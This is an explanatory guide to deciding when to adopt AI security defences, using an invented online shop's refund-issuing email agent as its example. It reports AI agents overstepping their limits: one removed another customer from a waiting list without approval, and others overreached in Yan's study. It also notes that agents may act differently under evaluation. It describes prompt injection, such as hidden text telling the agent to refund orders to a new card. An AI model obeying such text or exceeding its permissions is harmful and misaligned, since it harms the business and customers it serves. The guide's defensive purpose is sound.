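# Keeping the security of AI systems up to date without adopting untested defences

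## What protects an AI system, and the risks of adopting defences too early or too late

AI security is the practice of keeping AI systems under their owners' control when other people try to steal them, mislead them or use their capabilities without permission. An AI system is a model together with the software, data, credentials, tools and machines around it, and an attacker can start from any of these. Attacks change from month to month, and researchers and companies keep releasing new defences, such as filters, scanners and permission schemes. Anyone who runs an AI system has to keep deciding which defences to install and when, and there are risks in installing them too early or too late.

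NSS Labs, a company that tests security products, wrote in 2026 that most enterprises choose AI defences without a reliable way to check that they work. The company has a commercial interest in saying so. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a joint guide by the cyber security agencies of five governments, similarly describes immature standards and gaps in the available tools.

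### The parts of an AI system

An agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. For example, a company that sells goods online might run a customer-service agent that reads customers' email, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. The agent reaches its models through a gateway, and the company's developers publish its code through a build pipeline. This company is invented, but the agencies' guide describes a support agent whose compromise leads to tampering with refunds.

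An AI system is built around a model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict what text comes next. RAND, an American research institute, describes a model's weights as the learnable parameters that encode its core capabilities. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without the restrictions its owner put around it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes strictly partitioned data centres with one-way data links to stop the weights from getting out. An attacker might also gain direct physical access to sensitive machines, a route listed in Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. One defence is hardware that keeps the weights encrypted except during processing, though SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that deploying measures of this kind could take five years. The example company rents its models, so protecting the weights and the hardware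 is mostly its supplier's job.

The exposure of an AI agent that handles customer email begins with its prompt, the text the model works from. The prompt contains the company's instructions, the customer's email and any order records or help pages the software retrieves. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an AI system reads to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. An email might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, to refund the last five orders to a new card. The usual defence is a guardrail, a filter that checks what enters or leaves a model and blocks or flags anything it classifies as unsafe.

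Guardrails have not cured prompt injection, and nothing may. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why. In SQL injection, a much older attack, a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never reads the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives all its text as one stream and predicts the next piece regardless of who wrote the earlier ones. David C therefore advises buyers to be wary of any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk.

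Tools are the functions the agent can call, which here are the order look-up, the mailbox and the refund system. A tool's reply goes straight into the prompt, so an attacker who takes over an outside tool can feed the agent instructions through it. An allow-list limits what those instructions can achieve. It names the tools and actions the agent is allowed to use, and ordinary software enforces it from outside the model.

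The agent also has an identity, meaning the accounts and secret keys it uses to prove to other systems who it is. A thief who steals a key that several agents share can issue refunds in their name, and the logs will look normal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a separate identity for each agent, with its own keys and only the permissions its task needs.

A model gateway is software that routes an organisation's requests to AI models and usually holds the access keys. An attacker who breaks into the gateway's database can take the keys for every model supplier the organisation uses. Keeping the gateway on an internal network puts it out of most attackers' reach.

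The build pipeline is the automated process that tests, packages and publishes the company's software, often with access to powerful credentials. This makes it a likely target for a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust. For example, a malicious package can arrive as a routine update and run with the pipeline's credentials. The standard defence is pinning, which fixes each piece of outside software to one exact, verifiable copy so that it cannot change unnoticed.

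How much harm an attack does depends on how these parts combine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, describes what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The customer-service agent has all three. David C favours a simple rule for such cases, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger cannot issue refunds, so an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to either. The company could follow this rule by having staff handle every refund, but it would lose much of the saving that made the agent attractive, so it looks for a defence instead.

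### Too late and too early

Within a few weeks of 2026, LiteLLM, an open-source model gateway, showed the dangers of updating both too early and too late. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* reports that in March a group called TeamPCP published malicious versions of LiteLLM on the site where Python programmers download packages. Any company whose pipeline installed each new release immediately risked running the attackers' code, so teams that waited were safer.

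A flaw in the LiteLLM gateway, disclosed by its maintainers in April 2026, shows the risk of updating too late. It let anyone who could reach the gateway read its database without a password. *CVE-2026-42208* (Clark, 2026), a report for the security company Sysdig, recorded the first attempt to exploit the flaw 36 hours after the notice entered GitHub's global database of flaws. The attacker went straight to the three tables that hold keys and other secrets. Clark saw no use of stolen keys afterwards, so the attempt is not known to have succeeded. The maintainers had posted the notice on their own page four days before the global database listed it. Teams that watched that page therefore had more than five days to act before the first recorded attempt, while teams that relied on the usual alert feeds had a day and a half.

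Companies that delayed upgrading LiteLLM were also exposed to a second flaw. In June the American cyber security agency CISA confirmed that attackers were exploiting this flaw, which had also been public since April. Version 1.83.7 fixes both flaws, so companies that had upgraded to it in April were already protected against the second.

Defences carry the same risks as a gateway because both are software. A team that adopts a defence late stays open to well-known attacks. A team that adopts one early may find that it does not work, as buyers of some guardrails did once attackers adapted. The defence may also break the service, and faulty security updates have caused large outages. It may even give attackers a new way in. Security scanners, for example, need wide access, and attackers have hijacked them to get it.

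A defence can also look sound but protect less than its alternatives. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved each action as it came up, others left the review to a model, and the rest wrote rules in advance. Those rules set "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and opening private information.

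People who wrote rules in advance blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved case by case, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them during the day. A person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. The number of interruptions fell from 18 to about 11, so a buyer who measured only interruptions would have judged the scheme a success. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which feature caused the weaker blocking.

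### How a useless defence does harm

A weak guardrail can increase a company's losses if the company takes more risk because it feels safer. If nothing else changes, the guardrail at worst wastes money. Suppose the company has no guardrail and caps its agent's refunds at $50. A hundred successful malicious emails would cost it $5,000. If it then buys a guardrail and raises the cap to $500, another hundred emails would cost it $25,000 even if the guardrail stopped half of them.

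The figures are made up, but the calculation applies generally. Expected loss is the number of attempts, times the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal), times the damage from each success. If the company increases the damage from each success tenfold, the guardrail must stop more than 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed for the company to be better off than it was without a guardrail.

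Several studies suggest that people give AI agents more access when they feel protected. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found users significantly less willing to grant an agent permissions after it had made a mistake, so access depends on how reliable the agent seems. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. The practitioners' decisions on an agent's requests depended partly on how familiar they were with it and on the environment in which it ran, which includes any guardrails. Trust also affected how closely they checked its work. *The Mirage of Safety* (Abouzahra, 2026) proposes a theoretical "AI Guard-Down Effect", in which handing interpretation over to an agent makes a person less vigilant.

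The nearest thing to a measurement of this effect comes from antivirus software. Jardine (2020), in *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software*, surveyed 1,072 people and found that users of commercial antivirus products were more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year. The gap remained after Jardine corrected for people buying the software after an incident and for the software making them notice more incidents. The proposed explanation is risk homeostasis, in which people who feel safer take more risks until they are back near the level of danger they were used to. The gap shrank by about seven percentage points with each year of use. These are self-reports from one survey, and neither this work nor the studies of agents compared how many permissions teams granted with and without a guardrail. An effect in the same direction is plausible for AI agents,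 but any estimate of its size would be a guess.

Organisations are widening agents' access faster than they can check it. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% said they could see how their AI systems reach data, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. When respondents named their two main controls, guardrails ranked near the top, and an explicit definition of what the agent may do ranked last.

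### Why AI systems make the choice harder

A company may test a guardrail with one AI model and later use it with another that has different weaknesses. AI suppliers replace their models often, and a gateway lets the company send its requests to a different model without rewriting its code. By contrast, a team that tests a filter for an ordinary database can expect the result to hold until someone changes the database.

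Nobody can fully specify what an agent should and should not do. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not reverse it. A defence has to cover such an act in advance, though a rule against it is easier to write afterwards. Tests also give less reassurance than usual. The agencies' joint guide warns that identical prompts can lead to different actions, and that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

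Many defences are themselves models, and an attacker's wording can change their answers. A model that judges whether an email looks malicious gives only a probable answer, whereas a fixed rule in ordinary software, such as a cap on refunds, gives the same answer however the request is worded. Yan also built a working permission system in which a language model reads each tool's description and labels what the tool can do. On 100 tools that the developer had held back for testing, many of them deliberately hard, the model matched people's main label 90% of the time and their full set of labels 69% of the time. A dishonest tool-maker could write a misleading description, or plant a prompt injection in it aimed at the labelling model. Yan names this danger but did not test for it.

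The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised in July that AI-specific measures should add to established security practice and not replace it. For the company, that means keeping the refund cap no matter how good the guardrail looks.

### From first report to retirement

When a company learns of a new defence from a paper, a supplier or an alert, its team first asks whether the defence fills a gap the company actually has. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers a questionnaire that suggests controls to fit the user's own system. If there is a gap, the team judges how mature the defence is and tests it against attackers who change their methods in response. It also measures clean utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. Because the defence is software, the team vets its code, its supplier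 and the access it needs. The team may also apply a cooldown, a rule that a release must have been public for a set time before anyone installs it, with exceptions for urgent fixes. The defence first runs in shadow mode, in which it examines real emails and records its decisions without letting them take effect. The team then turns it on for a small share of the traffic and extends it if health checks pass, keeping a way to go back. After that, the team monitors the defence and repeats the tests whenever the model changes. It removes the defence when a better control takes over or when the defence no longer stops enough attacks to justify its cost and its access.

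## How security teams follow new threats, research and tools

Security teams need to know about a new defence before they can decide whether to adopt it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), published by the US government's standards institute, NIST, requires operators of US government systems to keep informed about security developments. It is a catalogue of numbered requirements called controls, many of which have blanks for each organisation to fill in.

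Control PM-15, which Cloudaware's *PM-15 Security and Privacy Groups and Associations* reproduces in full, requires organisations to keep lasting contact with selected security and privacy groups. Staff should use these groups to get training, keep up with recommended practices, techniques and technologies, and exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and incidents. PM-16 requires a threat awareness programme that includes sharing intelligence with other organisations. NIST's commentary on PM-16 suggests that organisations also share countermeasures they have found effective.

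FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, gives the current text of control SI-5 in *System and Information Integrity*. The control requires an organisation to receive alerts, advisories and directives continuously from outside bodies that it names, issue its own when necessary, and pass them to the right people. The organisation must also carry out directives on time or tell the issuing body how far it has fallen short. CSF Tools' *03.14.03* gives a similar requirement from SP 800-171, NIST's catalogue for contractors that hold sensitive government information.

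Control SI-2 in the same catalogue requires an organisation to test security updates for effectiveness and side effects before installing them, and to install them within a period that it sets itself. The controls also let each organisation choose its sources. The catalogue does not bind the online shop with the customer-service agent, but the shop has the same problem and probably fewer people to deal with it.

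### What each source delivers, and how late

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives each publicly known software flaw a CVE number, so that suppliers, scanners and customers can all identify it the same way. The programme relies on a US government contract, which ran into trouble in 2025. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan to write CISA's role in the programme into law. A software project can publish its own notice before any central list does, as LiteLLM did. A team can't follow every project this closely, but it can subscribe to the notices for its gateway and a few other critical parts.

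A CVE record is hard to use on its own. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score and a list of affected products, which scanners use to match the flaw to the software an organisation runs. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has added these details promptly only for priority flaws. These include flaws in software that NIST classes as critical and, according to The Hacker News' *NIST Limits CVE Enrichment* (2026), flaws on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had grown 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that its staff could not keep up even after processing about 42,000 in 2025, more than in any previous year. NIST moved its backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

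For the shop, this means that a flaw in a little-known AI component may sit in the database for months without a product list, and a scanner that depends on that list could miss it. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and anyone can email to ask it to complete a particular record. For the longer term, NIST asked in August for advice on adapting the database to AI-powered research, as Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. In September, CISA set out a framework for improving the CVE records themselves, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*.

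CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, started in 2021, lists flaws that attackers have already used. A listing is therefore a much stronger signal than a CVE record, but it comes later, by about two months for the second LiteLLM flaw. A flaw's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence of safety, because other trackers include more flaws. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's catalogue by 27 November. The security company VulnCheck had 1,363 entries for the year in its own catalogue by mid-November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026).

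Malicious packages, like the fake LiteLLM releases of March 2026, usually have no CVE number. Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* counted 192,742 of them in 2025, four times the number of new CVE records. Malicious packages have their own identifiers, which begin with "MAL", so a team needs a separate feed for them.

None of these lists covers prompt injection as a technique, because it is a weakness of language models in general rather than a fault in one product. MITRE, the American non-profit organisation that runs the CVE programme, maintains a knowledge base called ATLAS that sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal and method, and includes case studies and possible countermeasures. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes ranked lists of risks. Its 2025 list for language-model applications puts prompt injection first, and a separate list for agents,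 published in December 2025, begins with attackers hijacking an agent's goals. OWASP's first language-model list came out in 2023 and the 2025 edition in November 2024, so a team that waited for the next edition would learn of a new attack too late. The OWASP lists are better for checking whether a team has overlooked a whole class of attack.

AI developers publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results, usually on the day they release it. A card may report how often prompt injections succeeded against the model, though the developer chose and ran most of the tests. Developers' incident reports describe real attacks, but appear only after an investigation and omit what the developer prefers to keep private.

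Researchers often post their papers on arXiv, a public archive, before peer review. The reviewed version may appear at a security conference many months later, by which time attackers may have changed their methods and developers may have changed the defences it tested. A team that reads only conference papers will therefore see better-checked results about older defences.

Sharing groups pass warnings between organisations in the same industry. WaterISAC, the group for American water utilities, told its members about a CISA directive one day after its release, in *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)* (2026). Members could have read the directive themselves, so such a group is most useful for the information its members share in confidence.

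A centre specifically for sharing information about attacks on AI systems would suit the shop better. The White House called for one in its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Gold Eagle, a related US government clearinghouse, uses AI to handle reports of software vulnerabilities in general. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that some experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

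### Triage, step by step

Triage means sorting incoming items by urgency. The team first checks each item against an inventory of what the organisation runs. For the customer-service agent, a useful inventory lists the model and its version, the gateway, every outside package with its exact version, the tools, the accounts, and the person responsible for each. If an item matches nothing in the inventory, the team can drop it.

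The team then asks whether an attacker can reach the affected part. This is one of four questions in CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive that sets how quickly federal agencies must fix flaws. The other three are whether the flaw is on the exploited list, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack would give partial or total control. CISA publishes answers to these three for every CVE number, but only the organisation can determine whether its own system is exposed.

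CISA considers a machine exposed if outsiders can reach it over the internet. An AI agent needs a broader test, because anyone can send it a prompt injection by writing to the customer-service mailbox it reads, even if its server has no public address.

Teams next consider how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. The usual severity score, CVSS, rates how bad a flaw is from 0 to 10, including how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage would follow, but not how likely an attack is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, uses a statistical model to update this estimate daily for each CVE number. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* shows the two scores side by side for flaws that attackers already use.

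A team that fixes only critical flaws can miss others that attackers are already using. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) gives the severity scores of four flaws that CISA added to its list of exploited flaws on 20 November 2026. Three had critical scores of 9.8. The fourth, in a web portal made by SAP, had a medium score of 6.5, but attackers were using it too, and federal agencies had the same three days to fix it.

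Low EPSS scores also need care, because many small chances can combine into a large one. Suppose the shop's systems contain 50 unfixed flaws, each with a 2% chance of being exploited somewhere in the world in the next month. If the chances are independent, the probability that attackers exploit at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The chance of an attack on the shop itself is lower. EPSS forecasts matter less once a flaw is on the exploited list, since the attacks have already begun.

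The last step is to give the item an owner and a date. CISA's deadlines for federal agencies range from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The least urgent flaws can wait for the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. Deadlines depend on the circumstances, so an agency may get more time if it takes an exposed system off the internet. In the worst cases, the agency must also check whether an attacker got in before the fix. The accompanying guidance recommends starting within two hours after a flaw is added to the list of exploited flaws, which is hardly possible if the team must first find out who owns the machine.

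### A new filter goes through triage

Suppose the shop's team finds a new paper describing a filter that cuts the success rate of prompt injection to 0.5%. The team's inventory lists an agent that reads email from strangers and can issue refunds of up to $50. The filter checks text before it reaches a model, so it would suit this agent. The agent is also exposed to attack, because anyone can write to its mailbox.

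The likelihood is harder to estimate, because the technique has no CVE number and therefore no EPSS score. The team can search its past email for suspicious instructions and ask its sharing group whether others have seen such attacks. It also has to judge how likely the paper's claim is to hold up. A rate of 0.5% against a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who knows about it and rewrites the email until it gets through.

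| Outcome | When it suits the filter | What the shop does next |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The filter needs access to the model's weights, and the shop rents its model | Notes the reason, so that nobody repeats the work |
| Watch | The code is unavailable, or the paper leaves out how the filter was tested | Sets a review date and notes what would reopen the question, such as an independent test |
| Trial | The code is available and can run without access to refunds or keys | Tests the filter on copies of old email, with a named owner and an end date |
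| Adopt | The filter has held up in the shop's own tests, and its code and supplier have passed checks | Plans the installation |

If the paper comes with working code, the shop should test the filter on copied email, since the exposure is real and the test takes little effort. A 0.5% result in someone else's experiment doesn't justify using the filter with customers, and it certainly doesn't justify raising the refund cap. The shop should adopt an update like LiteLLM's version 1.83.7 more quickly, because it fixes a known flaw in software the shop already runs.

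### Where tracking breaks down

Security teams have far too much to read. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE records for 2026 by 13 November, Cornelißen reported. A separate tally stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's figure is about 316 records a day, which would take one person more than ten hours a day to read at two minutes each. In June, Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* had reported a much lower forecast for the year.

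Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. The increase includes serious flaws. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found about 1,300 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June, 3.5 times the previous monthly record. Some of the longer-term growth, though, is due to more organisations being authorised to issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities.

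Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reported that they had used 422 of the more than 40,000 published in 2025, and VulnCheck estimates about 1.4% for 2026. Help Net Security reported in June that the number of flaws needing urgent attention would stay roughly flat while the total rose. That now looks too hopeful, since KBY Technologies found 45% more additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws than in 2025. Sorting flaws by exploitation and exposure still removes most of the work, but more remains than a year ago.

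The flood is also changing how projects announce flaws. Since 26 October, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. Over 90% of the reports they received in recent years were for flaws below high severity. More people can now help with a fix, but attackers can read about the flaws before a fix exists.

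Automatic matching helps only if the inventory is complete. If a developer at the shop installed a second gateway for an experiment and never recorded it, an alert about that gateway would match nothing and the team would drop it. The team would believe it had dealt with the alert but would still be exposed. According to Inside Privacy, CISA's directive requires agencies to continuously identify and tag everything that outsiders can reach. For an AI system, that search has to include tools and mailboxes. It also has to cover more than the running service, and the guide by Hodgson and colleagues considers risks from design and development to operation.

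Much of the available research comes from companies that sell a remedy. Their numbers can still be right, and VulnCheck's counts are among the most useful available, but buyers should check how a headline figure was produced. Mondoo, which sells vulnerability management, counted 192,742 malicious packages but attributes 142,256 of them, almost three-quarters, to November 2025, when a self-spreading worm was active. The four-to-one ratio is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary week, though security teams do need a separate feed.

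Machine-written summaries can introduce errors that later summaries copy. *NIST gives up enriching most CVEs*, an automatically updated page, attributes the change to the vulnerability database to "budget constraints", while NIST's own announcement attributes it to the growth in submissions. The page also states that NIST has stopped producing its own severity scores, but NIST only stopped routinely adding a second score where the submitter had already supplied one. A team relying on the summary might wrongly conclude that it could no longer ask NIST for a score. AI assistance doesn't have to cause this problem. Cornelißen's article, which discloses that AI helped produce it, links its figures to their sources so that readers can check them.

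A tracker can also be out of date even if it was updated recently. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, rebuilt on 5 December 2026, still attributes the deadlines to a 2021 directive that CISA replaced in June. The dates come from CISA's catalogue and may well be right, but anyone relying on the page's explanation of the rules would be following the old ones. A team should check the original notice before acting on an item.

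There is little evidence on how well language models do triage, so giving one the whole job is risky. The labelling model in Yan's permission system had a somewhat similar job, and its labels often differed from people's. A team can test its own model by having people sort a sample of items first and comparing the results. Overall accuracy is the wrong measure, because so few items matter. If 14 of 1,000 flaws are dangerous, a model that flags nothing is right 98.6% of the time. A model that catches 12 of the 14 and raises 50 false alarms is right only 94.8% of the time, yet it cuts the reading from 1,000 items to 62. The team would still have to decide whether missing two dangerous flaws is acceptable.

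## Finding the gap a new defence should fill, and who decides

The shop's team has found a filter that would suit its agent, but it hasn't yet asked whether the same time and money would do more good elsewhere. To answer that, the team needs to list what could go wrong with the agent and which protections it already has. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, and Sounil Yu have made a free grid for this purpose, the AI Defense Matrix. Yu had earlier designed a grid for sorting security products in general.

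### The AI Defense Matrix

The columns of the matrix are the six functions of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of results that a security programme should achieve. Govern covers policy, responsibility and how much risk the organisation will accept. Identify means knowing what the organisation runs and what threatens it. Protect means putting safeguards in place, Detect means noticing and analysing attacks, Respond means acting on them, and Recover means restoring normal service.

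The rows are eight classes of AI asset: the platforms that run models, orchestration tools (the software that connects a model to its instructions and tools), AI-generated code, gateways, the model itself, training data, runtime data (the prompts, retrieved documents and stored memory that an agent works from) and agent identities. Zeltser and Yu, in *The AI Defense Matrix*, recommend going through every cell, starting with Govern, and marking each one as covered, partial or absent. The shop might fill in seven of the 48 cells like this:

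| Asset class | Function | What the shop has | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Govern | Nobody has decided who may change the model | Absent |
| Runtime data | Protect | Nothing checks a customer's email before the model reads it | Absent |
| Orchestration tools | Protect | An allow-list limits the agent to the mailbox, the order look-up and refunds | Covered |
| Agent identities | Protect | The agent has its own account, but its key never expires | Partial |
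| Gateways | Detect | The gateway logs every request, but nobody reads the logs | Partial |
| Agent identities | Respond | Staff can cancel the agent's key, but only in office hours | Partial |
| AI model | Recover | The gateway can switch to a second supplier's model | Covered |

The new filter would fill the gap in protecting runtime data, but the marks don't show how much each gap could cost. Suppose a thief steals the agent's key at six on Friday evening and issues one $50 refund a minute. If nobody can cancel the key until nine on Monday morning, the shop loses $189,000. The filter would not stop this, because the thief never sends an email. The team would probably do better to spend its next week setting up an on-call rota.

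The matrix also leaves out some useful defences. Zeltser and Yu give an asset its own row only if defending it takes AI-specific work, and leave everything else to Yu's older grid. A daily limit on total refunds is ordinary software with no obvious place in the AI matrix, yet it would reduce the weekend loss more than most AI products could. The eight rows may also change, because Zeltser wrote for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that he and Yu were not certain they had grouped the assets correctly.

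### NIST's Cyber AI Profile as a checklist

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), usually called the Cyber AI Profile, is a more detailed guide based on the same framework. It came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025 and considers each of the framework's outcomes in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft drew more than 1,400 comments. The Profile was still unfinished in November 2026, when the project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, gave its status as "Reviewing Comments". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses on the page in place of AI.

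A team can already use the draft as a checklist. The shop would read only the area on securing AI systems. Where the draft lists something specific to AI, the team checks the agent against it and adds any shortfall to the list of gaps. Other entries contain only the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", meaning ordinary measures are enough, but the team still has to confirm that those measures cover the agent. Commenters found the phrase ambiguous, and NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed a plainer statement that NIST had identified nothing specific to AI.

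The checklist may not help the team decide what to do first. The draft ranks each outcome from 1 to 3, but in April NIST said it would prefer to drop the rankings. Priorities differ between industries and go out of date quickly. A low rank could also make it harder for a team to get funding for something its organisation considers critical. The shop would have to rank its gaps by expected loss, as in the example of the stolen key.

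According to Zeltser and Yu's comparison, the draft does not explicitly name AI-generated code, so an organisation whose developers write software with AI should add such code to the list. It should also note which draft it used, since NIST reported that participants in a January workshop brought up the Profile's stability over time.

### What the market offers

Zeltser and Yu also keep a catalogue of which cells of the matrix each product covers, but it does not rate how well the products work. *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026) described the catalogue for buyers in July, and a companion article by Zeltser gives a total of 239 products.

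More than a hundred of the products cover runtime data, which is where the shop's filter belongs. Testing a hundred products at two days each would take most of a working year, so the shop can first shorten the list by asking where each product inspects traffic, which customer data leaves the company, and what happens to the agent when the product's service is down. It can then test the remaining two or three on its own email. In Zeltser's experience, competing products differ more in daily operation than in demonstrations.

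Fewer than a dozen products offer any help with responding to an attack or recovering from one. Zeltser and Yu searched for such products and mostly found announcements, promised features and general recovery tools with an AI label. To deal with its problem with the agent's key, the shop needs a written procedure, a named person and some practice, and it shouldn't wait for a product. There is little official guidance to copy, since NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists updating the agency's incident response guidelines as future work.

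About a third of the coverage claims in the catalogue fall outside the product's main purpose. Most products cover three or more cells, and only 16 cover just one. So a supplier can truthfully list prompt-injection defence as a feature of a product designed to keep an inventory of models. Buyers should ask what the supplier originally built the product to do, and test the feature they need even if the rest of the product has a good reputation.

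At least 24 of the 239 products (10%) already belong to a company that bought the product or its maker. The new owner may merge the product into a larger one, raise the price or stop selling it. A customer can prepare by asking for the right to end the contract if the supplier is sold, and for a way to export its own rules and logs.

### What other security teams do

In the summer of 2026, Zeltser and Yu surveyed over 300 security professionals about how their organisations protect AI. SANS Institute's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026) publicised the open call for respondents, and anyone whose job included securing AI could answer the ten questions anonymously. Respondents therefore selected themselves, and people who follow SANS or already knew the matrix were probably more likely to take part. Several may have worked for the same company. A team can usefully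 compare its own practices with the results, but they can't show what share of all organisations protects AI in any particular way.

Zeltser (2026) reports in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* that the most common protection was the general security tools and processes that organisations already had. Features from AI and cloud suppliers came second, controls that organisations built themselves third, and AI-specific security products last.

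Orchestration tools, runtime data and agent identities were the assets least likely to have a dedicated control. The catalogue contains more coverage claims for these three than for any other class: 244 for runtime data, 212 for orchestration tools and 142 for agent identities. Products for these assets are therefore on sale, and the lack of dedicated controls has some other cause. Teams may consider their general tools good enough, distrust the new products, or have deployed agents faster than they could buy protection. The first explanation looks weakest, because respondents most often named runtime data and agent identities as their biggest worries.

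The survey covered which controls organisations had, but not whether those controls stopped attacks. Most teams reuse existing tools, but this is not evidence that reusing them works.

### Five ways to fill a gap

A team can extend a tool it already runs, switch on a feature from its model supplier, build something itself or buy a product. It can also remove the access that creates the risk.

Extending an existing tool is usually cheapest, staff already know how it fails, and no new supplier gets access to the company's data. But its makers designed it for a different problem. The shop's email filter looks for dangerous links and attachments, so it would let through a polite paragraph telling the agent to refund five orders. Many tools that stop confidential data from leaving a company have a similar weakness because they match patterns, and a model can reword what it leaks. In a survey for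 Netskope (2026), which sells data protection, only 8% of respondents had controls that judge content by its meaning.

A model supplier's own protection takes little work to switch on, and the supplier can adjust it whenever the model changes. But the shop then depends on that supplier, and if its gateway switches to a second supplier during an outage, the agent may lose the protection without anyone noticing. The protection also works only with what the model receives, so it may be unable to check whether the shop has already refunded an order.

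Building a defence in-house works well for rules that depend on the shop's own business, such as allowing only one refund per order. These rules are short and rarely need changing. A home-made filter for prompt injections is much harder to maintain, because someone has to collect new attacks, update the filter and retest it for as long as the agent runs. A small company may have only one person who can do that.

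Buying a product gives the shop access to specialists who work on attacks full-time and may see them at many clients. But another company may then read the shop's customers' email, and attackers get one more piece of software to exploit. It is also hard to tell which product is best. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the US Congress's audit office, found no widely accepted criteria for assessing the defensive capabilities of generative AI, which many of these products use.

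Removing access works no matter what the attacker writes, and requires installing nothing. The agent would be less useful if staff handled every refund, but the shop can remove only part of the access. It could let the agent send refunds only to the card that paid for the order, which would defeat the email asking for refunds to a new card and inconvenience few genuine customers. It could also limit order look-ups to customers who have logged in, because a sender's address is easy to forge. Staff would handle the exceptions and would need enough time to read them, since people approved most of the overreach that got through in Yan's experiment.

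Many organisations have given AI agents access that they could reconsider. Respondents to a Netskope survey reported that agents could make changes in collaboration tools (53%), email (40%), code repositories (25%) and the systems that control who can log in (8%). In the same survey, 91% of organisations found out what an agent had done only after it had acted.

The value of each option depends on which others the team already uses. In the earlier example of a hundred malicious emails at $50 each, a filter that stops half of them saves $2,500. If 90 of the emails depend on sending money to a new card, the rule about cards alone cuts the loss to $500, and adding the filter saves only another $250. These figures are invented, but they give a good reason to remove unnecessary access first. The team can then check its existing tools and its supplier's features, write simple rules of its own,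 and buy a product for whatever risk is left. Buying a product is worth considering earlier when the agent can't do its job without the dangerous access, as with the customer-service agent, which has to read email from strangers.

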